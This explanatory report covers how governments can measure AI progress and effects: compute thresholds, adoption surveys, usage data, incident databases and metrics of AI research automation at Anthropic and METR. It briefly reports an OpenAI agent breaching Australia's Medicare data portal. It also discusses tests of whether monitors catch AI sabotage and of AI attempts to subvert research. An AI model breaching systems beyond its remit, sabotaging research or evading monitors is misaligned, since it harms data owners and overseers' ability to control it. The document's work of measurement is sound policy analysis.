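Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to run the model. It does about four more per parameter to work out the adjustments, for a total of about six. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an openly published model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations.

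If a developer does not publish those numbers, researchers can estimate the total computation from the hardware used. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch's data, gives the example of a laboratory that discloses using 30,000 H100s for 45 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. The total would then be about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

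Epoch's 90% intervals for training compute extend by a factor of 3 in either direction when it is confident in an estimate, 10 when its information is less reliable and 31 when it is speculating. About half of the 1,102 models it classes as notable have no estimate, and many of these are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. Among models with estimates, training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

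### Legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

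Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. GPT-6 Astra would exceed the European threshold even if Epoch's estimate were 31 times too high, but it would fall just below the Californian one if the estimate were ten times too high. Regulators therefore cannot rely on outside estimates near a threshold and need the developer's own count.

Better algorithms steadily weaken these thresholds. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. At the slow end of Barnett's range (threefold a year), a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ about two years from now. At the fast end (60-fold), that drop would take about seven months. California's law would then no longer cover a new model with that capability.

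Developers can also improve a model's results after training by giving it more compute while it works. On the robot benchmark RoboDojo, a longer step limit alone tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate. Running many copies on one problem helps in a similar way. OpenAI already used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, and none of that counts towards a threshold based on training compute.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. The filter also spares small firms, because reaching the thresholds is expensive. Running at 40% of full speed, an H100 would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much. After this first filter, regulators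 can use tests and other evidence to decide which models need closer attention. The AI Act partly works this way, since a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. California's law requires state officials to advise every year on whether its definitions need updating.

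This reply is persuasive for the first models to reach a new level of capability, because their developers usually use a great deal of compute. Smaller models that catch up later may fall under the threshold, but by then regulators will have had a chance to examine the larger ones. Regulators have to act quickly on the models the filter catches, because that chance may be short. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best openly published model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

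### Papers, patents and people

Before governments paid much attention to chips, they judged countries' strength in AI mainly by counting papers and patents. Counting publications, known as bibliometrics, can show which topics are growing, which institutions work together and whose results others cite. It can also measure how far AI has spread into other sciences. Epoch found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become more willing to admit using AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in four months.

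These counts are much less useful at the frontier, where companies have stopped publishing important details of their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If a leading researcher moves from a university to such a company, the number of papers may fall while progress speeds up. Many Chinese developers publish their models openly, so a count of public work may also make China look stronger relative to the United States than it is. As AI makes papers quicker to write, a rise in their number becomes weaker evidence that research has increased.

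Patent counts lag because offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, while the best AI models change every few months. Companies also file some patents to block competitors, and keep some of their best methods secret rather than patent them. Patent counts are probably more informative for robots, because a rival can take apart a new gripper and copy it, which gives the maker more reason to patent it.

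Counts of people, drawn from graduation records, job advertisements and professional profiles, can reveal shortages and movement between countries. They capture differences in ability poorly. In 2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to recruit a few top researchers, which suggests that it valued them far above the average employee. Headcounts will also become a poorer measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the research.

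### How much capability a unit of input buys

None of these counts can show how much capability developers get for their compute or money. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying that by Barnett's range of efficiency gains gives growth in "effective compute" of 15-fold to 300-fold a year. Efficiency gains, which nobody can count from outside, may therefore matter more than growth in training compute.

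Input figures can be misleading. Growth in new computing capacity slowed sharply after 2023, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This may be partly because the chips from the 2023 rush took time to install and use. The change also roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. An official who followed only chip sales would probably have expected progress to slow.

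A government could track the ratio between the two instead. If training compute is still growing fivefold a year, the index's recent rise of 14 points a year works out to about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A sudden rise in the ratio would suggest that developers had found a better method, or that AI was speeding up its own development. But officials would need training compute figures to calculate the ratio for new models, and many leading developers no longer publish them.

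## Surveys of use and reports of harm

A model that can do a bookkeeper's work changes nothing for bookkeepers until their employers start using it. Most of what governments regulate, from hiring to medical advice, is likewise affected only when AI is used, so chip counts and test scores leave out much of what policymakers need to know. Sales figures provide part of this information for robots. The use of AI software is harder to track, and governments mostly rely on surveys to learn who uses it.

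### Surveys of AI at work

To measure AI use, the US Census Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve. About 20,000 businesses, or one in ten, reply each time. In the latest results, 25.0% of American establishments use AI, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

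The polling company Gallup recruits a panel by random sampling and asks employed adults on it how often they use AI in their own role, with options from daily to never. In August 2026, 53% said they used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier round surveyed 23,717 employees and had a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

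*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a worldwide online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey has far fewer respondents, and they are mostly senior. Of those who answered a question about their own use of AI at work, 72% were executives or senior managers, and 36% of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but this does not correct for the number of respondents from large companies.

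| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 20,000 US businesses every two weeks | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Gallup | Roughly 23,000 US employees a round | The employee uses AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |

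Much of the difference depends on whether surveys count every firm equally or weight firms by their number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they use AI the most. If 37% of these large firms and 18% of the others use AI, then 18% of all firms use it, but 29% of employees work for a firm that does.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) reported that 41% of employees told Gallup in February that their organisation had integrated AI. Weighting by employment therefore accounts for about 60% of the difference between the Census and Gallup figures.

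The rest probably comes from the wording and from who answers. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Others may take the question to mean substantial use and leave out an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. Allen suggests that senior leaders, by contrast, may now feel pressure to report using AI because it makes their company look efficient, and that pressure could raise McKinsey's figure.

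Even professionals confuse the share of employees with the share of organisations. Gallup reports that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, then describes this as 49% of US organisations. A minister who repeated the second version would be giving a figure roughly twice the Census Bureau's estimate.

### Measuring the change in use

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function. Reported use in manufacturing was about 5% in the old series and about 12% in the new one. Across all businesses, reported use was a little under 10% in September under the old question and about 18% in December under the new one. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in three months.

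Growth is steadier within the new series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use between 17% and 20% from December to early May and found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Use has since risen to 25.0%, 2.3 points more than businesses expected.

Gallup did not change its survey question, but the measured growth in AI use at work depends on how much use a person counts. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for August 2025.

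| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | 39% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Daily use is the better indicator for most purposes, since a worker who tries a chatbot twice a year does not depend on it. McKinsey's headline measure has little room left to rise. It went from 88% to 89% in a year, while the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Survey questions can saturate as benchmarks do, so a government that tracks adoption needs to have more demanding measures of use ready.

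Businesses' plans might serve as a leading indicator of AI use. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares businesses' expected use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their expectations were almost exactly right, and recently they have been too low. Their plans therefore give a reasonable idea of the next six months, but the errors have not been consistent enough for an analyst to correct for them.

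McKinsey's respondents have been much worse at predicting job cuts. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain it. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected cuts, and governments should treat that figure with some scepticism.

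### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies have records of what people do with their products, so they need not rely on memory. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a continuous sample of sessions with Claude. Software sorts conversations by what they produce, whether they are for work, and which occupation usually does that kind of task. Anthropic publishes the totals for each category without identifying users.

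The data show changes from one day to the next. On 14 April, the day before the American deadline for filing taxes, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They fell sharply on 16 April. A Census survey covering two weeks would blur such a spike, and Gallup's quarterly survey would probably miss it.

Usage data also show how much of a task people hand over. In Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges between the user and Claude. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Gallup would count both writers as AI users, although the Claude Code user has delegated almost the entire job. Governments worried about automation or loss of human oversight would learn more from the number of prompts than from surveys of how many people use AI.

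But these are one company's customers, and they differ from the workforce. Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to the users' sessions. Roughly 30% of these respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. The company says the survey, which left out people who rarely use Claude, does not represent the general population.

Inferring people's jobs from their requests is risky too. Managers made up 23% of the survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers ask Claude for help with other things. Conversation records also don't show whether the user acted on the answer, discarded it or spent an hour correcting it.

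Most published figures are shares of conversations. If tax questions fall from 4% to 2% of the total while total use triples, people are asking 50% more tax questions. To track growth, a government would also need totals from several developers who use the same definitions. Methods would have to stay fixed too. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a sample from a single week, so some differences between editions may come from the change in sampling.

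Companies also decide which questions to ask of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI laboratories often address the laboratories' own questions, while public collections of conversations skew towards casual use. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This arrangement lets outsiders choose the topic, but they still have to trust the company's sampling.

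### Output and employment

Statistics on the whole economy avoid these gaps in coverage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that US output per hour worked outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, even though daily use of AI at work had risen by 60%.

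AI may still have had an effect. Statisticians record how much businesses produce and how many hours people work, but not which tools they use. If the new daily users, about 6% of employees, had each become 10% more productive, output per hour would have risen by about 0.6%. That is more than a quarter of the year's growth, but an ordinary change in demand or in the mix of industries could easily hide it.

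Surveys suggest that AI has made many individuals more productive but has had less effect on their organisations. In McKinsey's sample, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. These figures are based on opinions, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

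Economic statistics also take time to publish, and statisticians often revise their first estimates. The productivity figure for July to September came out in November. Revisions to employment figures can be larger than the effect analysts are looking for. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth for September and October by a combined 78,000, an average of 39,000 a month.

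Employers may also delay job cuts. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs related to automation. If they do so again, employment statistics will show little effect for years and then change suddenly in a recession, when it is hardest to tell what caused the losses.

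Economists try to isolate AI's effect on jobs by comparing industries that use it heavily with those that don't. Goldman finds a statistically significant relationship outside manufacturing between higher adoption and weaker job growth, although some of these industries may have been shrinking for other reasons. These comparisons depend on the adoption surveys, so a badly worded survey question also weakens the evidence on jobs.

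### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

A simpler method is to count the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Goldman's economists found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs lost when a company freezes hiring or does not replace people who leave, which may be why the monthly average is less than half of Goldman's estimate of monthly losses in June.

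The count can also include layoffs that AI did not cause, because a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, points out that companies are moving money from salaries to AI whether or not AI replaces the particular workers. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres might describe those layoffs as AI-related, even though they would result from the technology's cost rather than its capabilities.

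Challenger's monthly figures are too erratic to indicate the pace of progress. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that did not reflect a similar drop in AI's ability to replace people.

Neither count includes jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg notes that this is an estimate rather than a headcount, and that the work ends when the buildings are finished. Subtracting one number from the other would give a net effect that means very little.

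### How incident databases work

Surveys are of limited use for measuring harm because people often do not know that an AI system was involved in a decision about them. Researchers instead collect reports of individual events.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies on volunteers and editors. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. An event with 50 news stories therefore counts as one incident. The database includes near misses and harms that are alleged but not proven.

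The OECD automates more of the work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software scans news articles from around the world, identifies those about harm from AI and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which AI contributed to actual harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. Automation makes the monitor quicker and cheaper than human editing, but grouping errors can cause one event to be counted as several.

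Both depend mainly on what journalists choose to cover. The number of incidents they record is roughly:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in a year and 5% of them reach the news, so a database records 50. If journalists cover 10% the next year, the database records 100, although the number of harms has not changed. If coverage stays at 5% and each use is as dangerous as before, but use grows by 60%, as daily use at work did, the database records 80. A government should care about that increase too, because 60% more people have come to harm.

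Attention can also fall. Editors may stop running stories about chatbots inventing legal cases once such errors become routine, and the count of reported incidents would then drop while the harm continued. Dividing incidents by a measure of use would help with the second factor in the equation. The third factor is harder to estimate, and the best remedy is to collect reports that do not depend on news value, as American regulators do for driverless car crashes.

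In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the British government set up a national public repository of AI's harms, failures and unintended consequences. Regulators could add cases that no newspaper had covered. The recorded total would jump when they did, and officials would have to avoid presenting the jump as an increase in harm.

### Breach reports in Japan

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52.

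The rise in breach reports is a much better signal than a count of news stories. The regulator was already collecting these reports from organisations that had suffered a breach, and the rise was too large to be normal variation. It was visible within weeks, whereas productivity statistics take months. Detecting it also required no new institution or definition of AI.

The reports do not show how many of the breaches involved AI, although many people think a large share did. Victims usually know that someone broke in, but not whether the attacker used AI. A single attack on a software supplier could also lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports. Investigators would need to examine a sample of cases to distinguish between these explanations. Officials can reasonably warn organisations to strengthen their defences before that work is finished, because the advice is much the same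 whether or not the attackers used AI.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

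For three months, any official count of AI incidents in Australia would have left out one involving the government's own data. A register based on victims' reports, like Japan's, would have helped only if the people running the portal had noticed the intrusion. When victims do not notice an intrusion, the state depends on the company behind the agent to find and report it.

Late reports also distort trends. Suppose a breach happens in June but is reported in September. A database that sorts incidents by when they happened will undercount recent months until the late reports arrive, and one that sorts them by when they were reported will count the breach in the wrong month. Epidemiologists have the same problem with slow reports of disease, and they use past delays to estimate the missing cases. Analysts of AI incidents could do this too if databases recorded both the date of each incident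 and the date it was reported.

### Linking use to harm

Surveys, company records and incident reports each cover a different part of the path from a model to its effects. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments connect these sources in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They distinguish three kinds of information: which businesses build AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects result.

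Usage data can help show whether a complaint from one job applicant rejected by screening software is part of a wider problem. If hundreds of employers rely on the same few models, a bias in one of them could shut the same people out across an industry. A regulator could then go to the developer instead of investigating every employer. Stein and colleagues want each kind of information tied to a possible response in this way. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-wide data with doctors' observations and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

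Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking AI companies for a few figures, such as total use, use by industry and region, and how often AI applications operate other tools. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and has legal power to require businesses to answer its surveys. Regular figures from AI companies would replace some of the guesswork in the adoption surveys, although Stein and colleagues accept that a survey may be good enough for estimating the number of users.

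People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a government reading the transcripts. Two alternatives mentioned in the proposal are for users to volunteer their data, or for companies to remove identifying details and share only aggregates. Anthropic's pilot shows that outsiders can study usage without receiving the conversations. But aggregates are less useful for tracing a single incident, such as the Medicare breach, to its cause. For that purpose it would make more sense to require companies to keep detailed logs of what their agents do and release the logs only after a serious incident.

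Monitoring also needs funding. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring funded by industry can be of poor quality, while independent researchers need money and access. Competitors could use industry-by-industry figures to find gaps in the market, and criminals could learn from detailed incident reports which attacks work. Confidentiality reduces both risks, but when regulators in other industries promised full confidentiality, commercial interests conflicted with public safety.

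The costs seem manageable if governments begin with aggregate data from the largest providers, which already analyse their own usage for safety and commercial reasons. Incomplete coverage is a harder problem, because people can run openly published models on their own hardware, where no large host keeps records, and those who intend harm have the most reason to do so. Linked monitoring would therefore work better for mistakes and biases in widely used products than for deliberate misuse, which governments would still have to detect through its victims.

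## Data from inside AI companies

Surveys of use and reports of harm begin only when people outside a company can use its model. The company's own staff may have had it for months by then. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks both the date employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview and the date it was released. An official who tracks only releases will date such an advance too late and miss any model a company keeps for its own use.

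The delay matters more when progress is fast. The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so if staff use each new model for three months before its release, the public is about 3.5 points behind. At twice that pace, the public would be about seven points behind. During those three months, the model may also help build its successor.

### Too little evidence to detect an acceleration

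In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI research automation for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes what participants reported. An employee of a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. A successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

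Some participants expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and others expected slower gains that would level off early, but they broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible. Of the ways governments could be surprised, Toner and colleagues worry most about research speeding up in secret inside companies, with outsiders noticing little until the resulting systems start operating in the world.

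Toner and colleagues conclude that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is too limited to track research automation, and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Almost everything the public knows about research automation comes from what companies choose to release, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on it.

Better data would help, but it may not end the disagreement, because the two camps have different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks research is limited mostly by computing power can accept that AI writes nearly all of a company's code and still expect little acceleration in research.

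### Fourteen metrics of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could start to track. Several serve more than one purpose, but they fall roughly into four groups.

| What the metrics track | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
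| How much of it AI already does | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and spread of their performance; how compute is divided between activities; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without human approval |
| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score |
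| Whether oversight is keeping up | Tests of whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage; share of AI-generated work with defects; attempts by AI systems to subvert real research |

The first group provides leading indicators, because a model must be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. Developers already publish many such scores, but most of the tests cover software engineering and few cover choosing which idea to pursue.

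Figures in the second group come closer to what happens inside a company, but they can change for reasons other than automation. Compute's share of research spending, for example, should rise as AI systems replace researchers. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If the price of renting chips then rises by 30%, as it did in early 2026, the share rises to 84% without any new automation. The number of researchers has a similar weakness, because a fast-growing company may keep hiring even as AI takes over more of the work.

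Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the metrics together. The final group depends on what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, for example by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can review. A company would have good reason to worry if AI's role in important decisions grew while a rising share of its work had defects, even if neither change seemed alarming on its own.

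Several metrics can also compare safety research with work on making models more capable. If AI speeds up capabilities work much more than safety research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the protections against them. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and recommend that companies track the difference.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of them, including the division of compute and attempts by AI to subvert research, and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide one company's sharp acceleration if the others had not sped up, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

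### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing some measures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built its automation index in three stages:

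1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types of task, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the degree of automation.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, similar to the one for driverless cars, that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without any human involvement). The levels in between cover degrees of assistance and collaboration. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

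By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. No type of task had become fully autonomous.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably real, but it makes the change in the work look more sudden than it was, because the figure counts only tasks in the "AI leads" category. If people and AI shared much of the work in February, a moderate increase in Claude's part could have moved many tasks into that category at about the same time. An official would learn more from quarterly figures for the share of work at every level of the scale than from one percentage.

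Using Claude as the rater is a more serious weakness. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better work by people. If Claude has the same bias, it might give itself too much credit. A new version of Claude might also rate the same work differently, so part of any trend could come from a change in the rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having each new version re-rate some old tasks.

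For oversight, Anthropic reported among other things that a monitoring system had blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August.

The compute measure covered a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. A large training run that started or finished that week could make it unrepresentative. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not measure how much effort goes into safety research. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes the measure hard to use on its own. Changes in the share over time would be more informative, as would the number of people working on safety.

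Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check measures like these.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

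The scores included models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try these models itself. But METR had the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to them, so it could place them on the same timeline as public models. METR's later capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered only public models, so it could not make this comparison.

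METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and used March 2024 to October 2025 as the reference period. METR found that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commentator who redrew METR's graph, puts the recent rate at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

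| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same models under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the analysts' choices, such as which models to include. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An increase from 80% to 90% on a benchmark could be a small improvement or a large one, depending on how much harder the last questions are, and there is often too little data to tell which. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which will make the problem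 worse.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison across companies misleading.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, in which a grader can tell whether the model succeeded. METR was much less certain about progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this qualification and describes Anthropic as developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

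### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's team estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. The team was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In late 2025, when the index began to rise faster, factors other than AI probably mattered more.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

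METR's central figures imply a smaller effect from AI than the headline does. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's extra contribution is 0.72 times the old rate (80% of 0.9). Without it, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 divided by 1.18). The calculation is rough, partly because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the reference period.

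nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, proposes a different explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because agents were still weak. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then. They did so in late 2025, by a similar factor. Each company may therefore have had the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning at a different date.

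This would explain why METR found that causes other than AI seemed important in late 2025, and why its factor falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers, some of which had sped up earlier. It does not explain what the researchers said about trying more ideas. Outsiders also cannot test it against the evidence that persuaded METR that AI's share had grown by October.

A third possibility is that one unusually large model caused a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR found a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone, because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier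 one also fits the data quite well.

Which of these explanations is right matters more to a government than whether the factor is 1.6 or 1.9. After a one-time boost, scores should keep rising along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI's help is compounding, the line should keep getting steeper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year if the trend continues. One change in slope is weak evidence for this forecast, and repeating METR's measurement every few months would provide much better evidence.

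### Redactions and a dropped check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions affected them, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

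Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

The reason is plausible for some of this material. A description of a better training method could help a rival, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want the method to spread. The reason is weaker for a plain growth rate, from which competitors would learn that Anthropic was improving but not how. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also especially valuable to governments, which cannot measure efficiency gains from outside the companies. Giving the redacted version to the public and the full one to a few officials would resolve much of the conflict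 between secrecy and oversight.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has only the company's own figures for one week in July.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

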